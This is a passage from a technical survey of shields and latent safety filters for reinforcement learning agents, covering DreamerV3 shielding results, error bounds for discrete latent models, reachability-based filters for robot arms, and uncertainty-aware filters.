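| Critics | accurate costs beyond the rollout | two networks that learn from imagined rollouts |
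| Backup policy | a safe way out after each rejection | a policy that learns in the same world model |

The sample-size bound doesn't account for errors in these networks, and the errors can reinforce one another. If the world model wrongly predicts that the ice is firm, the cost head predicts no danger and the backup policy is trained as if walking across were safe. The violation counts therefore show how well the whole system worked in particular games, but they can't confirm that the theorem's conditions hold.

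### Results on five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five games with labels for unsafe events. The agent must not get hit or overheat in *Assault*, step out of bounds or shoot too early in *DoubleDunk*, crash in *Enduro*, or lose energy or a life in *KungFuMaster*. In *Seaquest* it must not get hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a diver. Each game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at each step, so the dynamics are random. Each agent trained once, for 10 million interactions.

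The main baselines were DreamerV3 without a shield and DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for violations to the objective and adjusts its weight during training:

| Game | Violations: no shield | Shield | Penalty | Best score: no shield | Shield | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 |
| *DoubleDunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
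| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 |
| *KungFuMaster* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 |

All of these violations happened while the agents were learning. The shield reduced them by 97% in *KungFuMaster* and 92% in *DoubleDunk*, but by only 21% in *Enduro*. In *Enduro*, IQN (129,012 violations) and Rainbow (108,000), which have neither a world model nor a shield, had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation for this.

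The improvements in *KungFuMaster* and *DoubleDunk* are probably too large to be due to chance, but a single run per game is weak evidence for the smaller ones. The scores are also less informative because each is the best single episode of a run. The jump in *Seaquest* from 4,860 to 145,550 could be due to one run happening to discover a good strategy. Still, the shield plausibly helps agents score in these games, since an agent that avoids being hit survives longer.

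The remaining violations are frequent relative to the shield's threshold. A 10% chance of a violation in every 30 steps would allow about one isolated violation per 300 steps, but *Enduro* had one per 76. The comparison is rough because a single crash may count as a violation on several consecutive steps, and the total includes the start of training, when the model was still untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an agent learning everything from scratch has few guarantees early on, and suggest starting from existing data.

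### Results in continuous control

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach goals while avoiding unsafe regions. The robot receives 64×64 images and controls continuous forces. The quickest route to a goal may lead through an unsafe region, so avoiding danger can conflict with collecting reward. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied the original shield to these tasks, returns varied widely. They suspect this happens because the task policy heads for an unsafe region, the backup policy brakes, and the task policy then heads the same way again, having never learned that the region is unsafe.

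They therefore tried three ways of giving the task policy information about safety. The first subtracts a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward signal. The second, PLPG, also gives less weight to actions that make it harder for the backup policy to stay safe. The third, COPT, finds imagined futures that contain a violation and reduces the weight of their rewards. The baseline is again DreamerV3 with the adjustable penalty and no shield. Each cell gives the return at the end of training and the total number of violations, averaged over five runs:

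| Task | Shield, cost penalty | Shield, PLPG | Shield, COPT | Penalty without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PointGoal1*, 1M frames | 17.32 / 9,354 | 17.76 / 13,937 | 18.19 / 10,766 | 19.15 / 24,996 |
| *PointGoal2*, 1.5M frames | 10.64 / 29,720 | 10.30 / 30,673 | 9.16 / 30,839 | 15.78 / 52,157 |
| *CarGoal1*, 1M frames | 8.87 / 11,423 | 5.86 / 13,236 | 5.96 / 14,500 | 11.23 / 28,639 |

The shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the baseline. This is stronger evidence than the Atari results because each method was run five times. But the shielded agents also had a lower return on every task. In *PointGoal2* it was lower by about a third, although they were still improving when training ended. In *PointGoal1*, the differences in return are small compared with the uncertainty.

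Goodall and Belardinelli also extended training on *PointGoal1* to 10 million frames. The agent with the simple cost penalty became unstable and ended with a return of 16.60. PLPG reached 19.45 and COPT 18.66, close to the baseline's 19.74, so their lower returns in the shorter runs may partly reflect slower learning.

These results don't isolate the effect of the shield, because the shielded agents and the baseline use different penalties, and an agent that has learned to avoid unsafe regions needs fewer interventions. Even the best shielded agent had more than 9,000 violations on the easiest task, about one for every 107 frames. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot couldn't learn this way.

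### Learning the dynamics of an observed state

Two shields from 2026 also learn the dynamics, but they observe the state. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try every action in every state of a simulator and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. The agent starts with a risk budget $p$ and declares, with each action, the budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield permits this choice if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the expected next budget does not exceed the current one. Because the agent commits to these budgets before it knows the outcome, it can take the fatal door in one of the two rooms from the earlier example but not in both. The method requires knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any possible transition can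 have. In the experiments, shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed the required safety level when data were scarce, while the robust shields met it but led to lower rewards. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, handle continuous systems whose state the agent measures with a known level of noise. They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The designer supplies a backup controller and a safe region that this controller never leaves. The shield permits an action at time $t$ only if, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$, the backup controller could then return the system to that region without a violation on the way.

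Observing the state makes it possible to bound the failure probability of a whole run on the real system. For robust shielding, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{the run ever violates the specification})\le p,$$

with a confidence over the sampled data that the designer chooses, 95% in the experiments. For recovery-based shielding, a system that starts in the safe region stays safe for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\varepsilon_t$, provided that the Gaussian process describes its own uncertainty correctly. Robust shielding can check its model by counting how often an action leads from one known state to another. A latent world model has no fixed list of states to count, and its encoder keeps changing as it trains.

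## Discrete latent models with measurable error bounds

A Dreamer-style world model has too many latent states to check its predictions one state at a time. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a model with only 512 to 65,536 latent states, which standard verification tools can handle. They use real transitions to measure how far the model is from the real process, which gives a bound on the error of any failure probability calculated in the model.

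### Building a small latent model

The method starts with a policy trained by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and records transitions as the agent runs it. It uses these transitions to train an encoder $\phi$, which turns each state into a string of bits called the latent state; a latent transition function $\bar{\mathcal P}(\bar s'\mid\bar s,a)$; and a new policy $\bar\pi$, which chooses actions from the latent state alone. The new policy learns to imitate the original (this is called distillation), and the guarantees apply only to $\bar\pi$.

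In this version the agent observes the full state, which consists of two to eight numbers in the test tasks. The designer supplies a function that labels every state, for example as "pole has fallen", and the encoder copies these labels into reserved bits of the latent. A safe and an unsafe state therefore never share a latent. In the rollout-based shields, a network had to predict the labels instead.

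Training was difficult at first because the encoder tended to give every state the same latent. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by changing the weights of the loss terms during training and replaying transitions from rarely used latents more often. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) switched to an objective based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With this objective, the encoder no longer collapsed to a single latent, and distillation was up to ten times faster.

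The 2023 model also predicts each bit of the next latent state given the earlier bits. Suppose a move leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state the other half. A model that predicts the "goal" and "unsafe" bits independently gives each a probability of 0.5, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to reaching the goal and an unsafe state at the same time.

### The transition loss

From a real state $s$ and an action $a$, there are two ways to get a distribution over next latents. One is to let the real system move and encode the result, which gives $\phi\mathcal P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The other is to encode $s$ first and let the latent model move. The local transition loss is the average total variation distance between the two:

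$$L_{\mathcal P}=\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\xi}\,D_{TV}\big(\phi\mathcal P(\cdot\mid s,a),\ \bar{\mathcal P}(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here $\xi$ describes how often $\bar\pi$ visits each state and takes each action in the long run. A local reward loss $L_{\mathcal R}$ averages the difference between real and latent rewards in the same way, but failure probabilities depend only on the transition loss. A global loss would cover the entire state space and is often infeasible to measure.

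For example, a robot drives around a circular track with 100 positions, one position per step. The encoder groups them into ten sections of ten, and the latent model moves to the next section with probability 0.1. In the first nine positions of each section, the robot is certain to stay in its section, so the model is off by 0.1. In the last position, it is certain to leave, so the model is off by 0.9. The loss is $0.9\cdot0.1+0.1\cdot0.9=0.18$.

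A lower loss doesn't always mean a more useful model. If the latent model predicted that the robot never leaves its section, the loss would fall to 0.10, but the model would also predict that the robot never reaches a hazard further along the track.

Calculating the distance directly would require many samples from exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the loss from $T$ ordinary transitions:

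$$\hat L_{\mathcal P}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[1-\bar{\mathcal P}(\phi(s_{t+1})\mid\phi(s_t),a_t)\big].$$

Each term is the probability that the latent model assigned to all outcomes other than the one that occurred. By Hoeffding's inequality, $\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ transitions are enough to estimate this upper bound to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.005$, that is 33,423 transitions. The formula assumes that the transitions are independent, but successive steps of one run are not.

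The estimate can be much larger than the loss. If a door opens with probability 0.5 and the model predicts exactly that, the loss is zero but the estimate is 0.5. A high estimate can therefore come from a bad model or from a good model of a random process.

### How the discount factor magnifies the loss

Let $V(s)$ be the discounted probability of failure from $s$ under $\bar\pi$, in which a failure after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$, and let $\bar V$ be the same quantity in the latent model. The papers prove that

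$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\xi}\big|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))\big|\le\frac{\gamma L_{\mathcal P}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof bounds the average gap on the left, $G$, by expanding both values one step. After that step, the values can differ because the latent model gives the next latents different probabilities, which adds at most $L_{\mathcal P}$ on average, and because there is still a gap at the next state. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so this remaining gap also averages $G$. Discounting gives $G\le\gamma(L_{\mathcal P}+G)$, and solving for $G$ gives the bound.

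| $\gamma$ | Loss multiplied by | Bound for a loss of 0.01 | Weight of a failure 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.99 | 0.90 |

Both values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more carries no information. A smaller $\gamma$ tightens the bound, but only because it gives late failures little weight.

The bound can also be very loose. On the circular track with $\gamma=0.99$, a loss of 0.18 gives a bound of 17.8. But if one of the ten sections is unsafe, the real and latent values differ by at most 0.09.

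Sampling errors grow by the same factor. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the number of transitions needed to estimate the bound. At $\gamma=0.99$, estimating it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 150 million transitions.

### Checking a property in the latent model

Once $\bar\pi$ is fixed, the latent model is a list of latents with known probabilities of moving between them. A model checker can then calculate $\bar V$ by value iteration. It gives every failure latent the value 1 and every latent where the run has ended safely the value 0. It then repeatedly replaces each remaining value with $\gamma$ times the average value of the next latents, until the values stop changing. On average over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits, the real value is at most the latent value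 plus the error bound. The model checker can also use the same model to check other properties.

Delgrange and colleagues did this in 2023 for five standard control tasks with $\gamma=0.99$. Failure meant an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, not reaching the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum. The error bounds in the table follow from the measured losses:

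| Task | Latents | Estimated transition loss | Resulting error bound | Latent failure value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of these latent results proves anything about the real task. The 2021 models had similar losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The 2021 paper describes these losses as upper bounds on the difference in value, but its theorem multiplies them by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to get the bound.

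The latent failure values are also harder to interpret because they are discounted. CartPole's 0.032 could mean that the pole falls almost immediately in 3% of runs, or that it always falls after about 344 steps. The value does imply that, in the latent model, the pole falls within 100 steps with probability at most $0.032/0.99^{100}$, or about 9%.

The models are probably better than their bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted return of $\bar\pi$ in the real task and in the latent model. The difference ranged from 0.04 in LunarLander to 4.3 in Pendulum, on a scale where returns can theoretically lie between −50 and 50. But a return sums up a whole run, so a model can predict it well and still be wrong about rare failures.

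### Rare states and the starting state

Even a small bound would hold only on average over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits. If the robot visits a state once in 10,000 steps, and the latent model predicts no failure there but the real robot always fails immediately, the error adds only 0.0001 to the average gap. To rule out such an error at $\gamma=0.99$, the loss would have to be below about $10^{-6}$, and confirming that by sampling would take more than a trillion transitions.

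The papers also give a bound for individual states. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a latent, then

$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)|\le\frac{\gamma L_{\mathcal P}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac1{\xi(s_1)}+\frac1{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

The last factor is at least 10,000 if the robot visits either state only once in 10,000 steps. In a continuous space, a single state usually has probability zero, which makes the bound infinite.

The 2024 paper proves that, for a run from the start, the real and latent values differ by at most $L_{\mathcal P}/(\xi(s_{\text{reset}})(1-\gamma))$, where $1/\xi(s_{\text{reset}})$ is the average length of an episode. With episodes of 100 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 10,000 times the loss $L_{\mathcal P}$. The theory also assumes that the system always returns to its starting distribution, even after a failure, which is true of a simulator that resets but not of an aircraft that has crashed.

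### After a shield changes the policy

A designer could use the latent model to calculate the risk of each action and build a shield, as with a known MDP, but the shield could be unsafe. The loss covers only the actions that $\bar\pi$ takes, and a shield changes which actions the agent takes. If $\bar\pi$ never moves down from B on the six-cell grid, the latent model could wrongly predict that the ice below is firm without increasing the loss. A shield that relied on this prediction would let another agent step onto the ice.

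For actions that $\bar\pi$ takes occasionally, the increase in loss is limited. If the shielded agent encounters each state-action pair at most $c$ times as often as $\bar\pi$ did, its loss is at most $c$ times as large. This is still a weak guarantee for a backup policy. If $\bar\pi$ brakes in 1% of its visits to a state and the shield brakes there every time, $c$ is already about 100. As with the conformal shield's threshold, the designer can measure the loss again with the shield running, but the result holds only until the agent or the shield changes. This also requires running the shielded agent before its error is known, which is easier in a simulator than on a real machine.

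In 2024, Delgrange and colleagues studied a similar change. They divided a large grid with moving adversaries into rooms and trained four latent policies, one for leaving a room in each direction. A planner then chose a policy for each room, which changed where the policies started and which adversaries they met. Delgrange and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the losses before and after such a change are unrelated.

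The theorem limits the increase if training covers all the states that can occur later. If training also uses exactly the same possible entry states, the theorem gives an explicit factor, which is the largest ratio between the old and new probabilities of an entry state, raised to the power of the number of states. With only 400 states and a ratio of 1.1, this factor is about $4\cdot10^{16}$.

The estimated losses of the four policies were between 0.48 and 0.78. The resulting controller often reached its goal, which a standard deep reinforcement learning agent did not learn to do. A higher value is better here, because it is the discounted probability of reaching the goal without running out of lives:

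| Rooms | Lives | Runs that reached the goal | Latent value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3×3 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5×5 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| 5×5 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 7×7 | 7 | 2.7% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |

The predicted and observed values in the last two columns differ by a factor of between 1.8 and about 760, although the paper describes them as close. The latent model was too optimistic every time, which is the dangerous direction of error for a shield. Its values still rank the five settings almost in order of success rate, so they may help a designer choose between controllers.

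Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution. He gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. He proposes estimating the error separately for each region, updating it as the robot collects data, and treating routes with too little data as uncertified. A shield could then block the uncertified routes. The paper is a research agenda, so no experiments yet show how well this works.

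### Learning a belief update

*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that don't observe the state. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator can read from memory and a laboratory can measure with additional sensors. After training, the agent uses only its observations and past actions.

Because the encoder takes the true state as input, it can give K and L in the corridor different latents even though the sensor reading is the same. The latent model also learns which observation to expect in each latent. Bayes' rule then gives an exact belief over latents, but summing over all latents at every step is usually too slow. A second network therefore learns to approximate the update. It takes the previous belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs the parameters of the next belief. Training minimises the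 KL divergence between this belief and the one given by Bayes' rule in the latent model. The policy chooses actions based on the belief parameters.

The bound is about expected returns $V(h)$ after a history $h$, again on average over the histories that the policy produces:

$$\mathbb E_h\big|V(h)-\bar V(h)\big|\le\frac{L_{\mathcal R}+L^{b}_{\mathcal R}+R^*L_\tau+\gamma K\,(L_{\mathcal P}+L^{b}_{\mathcal P}+L_\tau+L_O)}{1-\gamma},\qquad K=\frac{R^*}{1-\gamma}.$$

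$R^*$ is the largest latent reward in absolute value. $L_\tau$ measures how far the learned belief is from the exact latent belief, and $L_O$ measures the error in the predicted observations. $L^b_{\mathcal R}$ and $L^b_{\mathcal P}$ compare the rewards and transitions of the true latent state with those of a latent state drawn from the belief. The discount factor now enters the bound twice. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, $L_{\mathcal P}=0.01$ alone adds 49.5 to the bound, while the returns lie between −50 and 50.

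One of these terms, $L^b_{\mathcal P}$, can stay large even if the model and the belief are perfect. If the robot in the corridor is equally likely to be in K or L and moves down, a latent state drawn from its belief is wrong half the time. When it is wrong, one of the true and drawn states leads to the exit and the other to the hole, so $L^b_{\mathcal P}$ is 0.5 in this situation. The bound is therefore weakest when the hidden state determines whether an action is safe, which is when the belief matters most for shielding.

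Avalos and colleagues compared their agent with a recurrent agent, which summarises the history without an explicit belief, and with DVRL, which learns beliefs through a particle filter. They trained each method five times per task. In a card game where the agent has to name the suit it saw eight steps earlier, only their agent learned to remember the suit. It also earned the highest reward in a version of Space Invaders that hid the aliens' direction and made friendly and enemy shots look the same. In CartPole without velocity readings, their agent learned more slowly than the recurrent agent but eventually caught up. These tests measured rewards, so they suggest that the learned belief works as memory, but they don't show how often a shield using it would fail.

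## Latent safety filters trained by reachability analysis

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a safety filter inside a latent world model, with labelled images as the only description of failure. This is useful for hazards that are easy to recognise but hard to write as equations. For example, if a robot arm pulls an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets fall out. Anyone can recognise the spill in a photograph, but working out when it became unavoidable would otherwise require a model of the arm, the soft bag and every sweet. The rollout-based shields generate imagined futures before every action, whereas this filter uses them only during training, so each decision needs just one predicted step.

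### Reachability and the point of no return

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends the pruning used in a classical shield to systems with continuous states. It starts from a set of failure states and computes the larger set from which the system will fail whatever it does. For example, a car that drives at 1 metre per second, can't brake and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second has a minimum turning radius of 0.8 metres. If it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres, it has to start turning at least 0.53 metres before the edge to avoid hitting it.

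A margin function $\ell(s)$ describes the failure set. It is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, like the distance to the obstacle. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from $s$ onwards, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, the value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

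$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

With the maximum taken over actions and the minimum over margins, a state's value is the lowest margin reached from it under the best actions. Good steps therefore can't offset a crash, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards. On the six-cell grid, the margin is −1 in the pit and 1 everywhere else, so the value is 1 in the four winning cells and −1 on the ice and in the pit.

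An exact value function guarantees safety by the same induction as a classical shield. If $V(s)\ge 0$, the current state isn't a failure, and some action leads to another state with $V\ge 0$.

### Working backwards from a spill

In the latent version, the latent $z$ replaces the state, the learned dynamics replace $f$, and a classifier replaces the distance. One of the latents has 544 dimensions, far too many for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues train networks by reinforcement learning on a discounted equation:

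$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next latent. If the model's predictions are random, the equation uses the average of $V(z')$. The discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes repeated updates converge to a single solution.

Suppose the bag lies on the table in $z_0$. If the robot yanks it, the bag tips in $z_1$, the sweets slide in $z_2$ and they lie on the table in $z_3$. Once the bag tips, no action can prevent the spill. The classifier gives $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ a margin of 1, because nothing has spilled yet, and $z_3$ a margin of −1. Spilled sweets stay spilled, so $V(z_3)=-1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the earlier values are

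$$\begin{aligned}V(z_2)&=0.1\cdot 1+0.9\cdot\min\{1,-1\}=-0.8,\\ V(z_1)&=0.1\cdot 1+0.9\cdot\min\{1,-0.8\}=-0.62.\end{aligned}$$

If yanking were the only option in $z_0$, its value would be −0.458. But the robot can also leave the bag alone, so $V(z_0)=1$.

During a run, the filter predicts the latent $\hat z'$ that would follow the proposed action and applies a switching rule:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}\text{the task policy's action} & \text{if } V(\hat z')>\epsilon,\\ \text{the backup policy's action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

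The yank leads to a value of −0.62, so the backup policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. The value estimates whether the backup policy can still prevent an accident, which the rollout-based shields never checked. This estimate is only as good as the world model.

The discount weakens warnings about distant failures. A latent $n$ steps before an unavoidable spill has the value $1-2\gamma^n$, which is positive from $n=7$ onwards when $\gamma=0.9$, so a filter with a threshold of zero would still let the robot continue. A threshold of 0.3, which Nakamura and colleagues used on their real robot, would catch the failure up to nine steps ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a threshold of zero, the filter would catch it up to 68 steps ahead.

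Averaging over random outcomes can also hide a risk, as it can with the critics in approximate model-based shielding. Suppose the best action from a latent leads to a value of −1 a quarter of the time and to a value of 1 otherwise. With $\gamma$ close to 1, that latent gets a value of about 0.5, which passes even a threshold of 0.4.

### Training from labelled images

The classifier $\ell$ learns from images that people have labelled as safe or failed. With $E$ for the encoder and a positive constant $\delta$, training minimises

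$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe } o}\max\{0,\ \delta-\ell(E(o))\}+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed } o}\max\{0,\ \delta+\ell(E(o))\}.$$

The loss is zero when every safe image scores at least $\delta$ and every image of a failure scores at most $-\delta$. The loss is averaged separately over each group, so a few hundred images of spills count as much as many thousands of harmless ones. The labels can only mark failures that the camera shows.

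The value function and the backup policy then train entirely inside the frozen world model. Each imagined rollout starts from the latent of a stored observation. In the car experiments, rollouts last 25 steps because longer ones drift away from the world model's training data. This phase causes no further failures, but the world model's training data has to include some. In the bag task, 150 of the 1,300 recordings show the robot spilling sweets.

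The exact theory's guarantee does not carry over, because the latent filter approximates every part of it:

- The encoder can give two different physical situations the same latent. No camera image shows exactly where the sweets are inside the bag.
- The learned dynamics can predict a next latent that differs from the real one.
- The classifier can mistake a failure for a safe state, especially in an imagined latent that matches no labelled image.
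- The value network satisfies the discounted equation only approximately, and the discount itself moves the boundary between safe and doomed.
- The backup policy is a network that only approximates the best action. It also seeks out high values, which draws it towards actions whose safety the value network overestimates.

The induction requires the equation to hold in every state the robot visits, so a single overestimate can invalidate it. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They leave open how errors in one part affect the others.

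### A car, two blocks and a bag of sweets

The car is a useful test because its exact value function can be computed. Nakamura and colleagues trained one filter on images and another on the true state, using the same learning method. The image-based filter classified 1.4% of the truly unsafe states as safe, against 5% for the state-based one, but raised more false alarms. The image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which this was still possible, and the state-based one from 246. The world model was trained on 2,000 recordings of random driving, including collisions, so its data covered this small environment well.

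When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could keep the car safe. This kind of gap makes a filter too cautious, whereas missing examples of failure make it too permissive.

In a simulated manipulation task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. In one recording the red blocks had fallen by step 28, but the value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. The comparison method, SQRL, blocks actions whose estimated risk of a violation is above a threshold. It failed in 28% of runs at a threshold of 0.1, and at 0.05 it failed in 22% and left the task unfinished in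 70%.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm, using a task policy they had deliberately trained badly. The policy learned from demonstrations in which people lifted a bag of sweets by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

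The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of a different brand, which were stiffer and held different sweets. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the dynamics model had not been trained on how they move.

### Imagined futures outside the training data

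A world model can also make a dangerous action look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of the car but left out any recording in which it entered a certain rectangular hazard. When the model simulated the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the image. The model had never learned what happens inside the hazard, so it predicted something familiar instead. A filter trained on these predictions learns to treat driving into the hazard as safe.

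Their filter, UNISafe, treats high model uncertainty as a failure. Looking at the predicted latent alone is not enough to detect the problem, because the imagined car is in an ordinary place. The uncertainty has to come from the transition, so Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. Each network $k$ outputs a Gaussian distribution $p_k$, and the uncertainty is

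$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

$H$ is an entropy, which grows as a distribution spreads out. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, as they should for a random process, the two terms are equal and $u=0$. If two networks make equally precise predictions that don't overlap, $u=\ln 2\approx0.69$. The score measures disagreement between the networks, which usually indicates a lack of data.

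The filter replaces the classifier's margin with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon_u$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scale. With $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon_u=0.5$, a transition with $u=0.9$ gets a margin of −0.4, even if the classifier rates the predicted latent as safe. The safety Bellman equation then carries this negative margin back to earlier states, so the filter learns to turn away before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

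Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. They treat each recording as one example, because its successive steps depend on each other. The score of a recording is the uncertainty level that at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{step}}$ of its steps exceed, and the threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. For a new recording from the same distribution,

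$$\Pr\big(\text{at least } 1-\alpha_{\text{step}} \text{ of its steps have } u\le\epsilon_u\big)\ge1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}.$$

The calibration guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit how often the filter misses unfamiliar transitions, so even an infinite threshold would satisfy it. The calibration set can't contain labelled examples of unrecorded situations, so Seo and colleagues claim assurance only for the calibrated component, not the whole filter.

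In a test where all 1,000 training recordings stayed clear of the failure zones, the filter with the calibrated threshold correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it identified 43% of the unsafe states. A detector that measured only how unusual the latent was, without the action, identified 56%.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

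| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with the disagreement score | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the disagreement score cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but the arm still failed in one in five runs, and the filter overrode five times as many actions. Using total variance instead, which doesn't separate randomness from lack of data, led to slightly fewer failures but far more often stopped the arm from finishing. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which a real arm had knocked over a Jenga tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain latent filter.

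Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a car moving at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With UNISafe, the disagreement score stayed low everywhere and the car hit the obstacle. They instead compare each prediction with the latent inferred from the next image, and make the filter more cautious when the error grows.

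### Correcting an action without replacing it

The switching rule either accepts an action or discards it completely. If a person or a task policy tries to lift the bag badly, the backup policy may simply hold it down, which is safe but doesn't finish the job. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. In Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, the filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

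$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,\pi_b(z))-\epsilon\big),$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the safety value after taking action $a$ and $\pi_b$ is the backup policy. If the backup action would leave the robot 1.0 above the threshold and $\alpha=0.85$, the chosen action must leave it at least 0.85 above. The permitted loss shrinks as the robot approaches the boundary, so the filter intervenes gradually.

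The earlier latent value functions are poorly suited to this. A classifier gives nearly the same high score to every image without a spill, so the value hardly changes until failure is close, and the filter can't tell which of two actions is safer. The paper proves that if the dynamics stretch distances between states by a factor of at most $L_f$ per step and $\gamma L_f<1$, then

$$L_V\le L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

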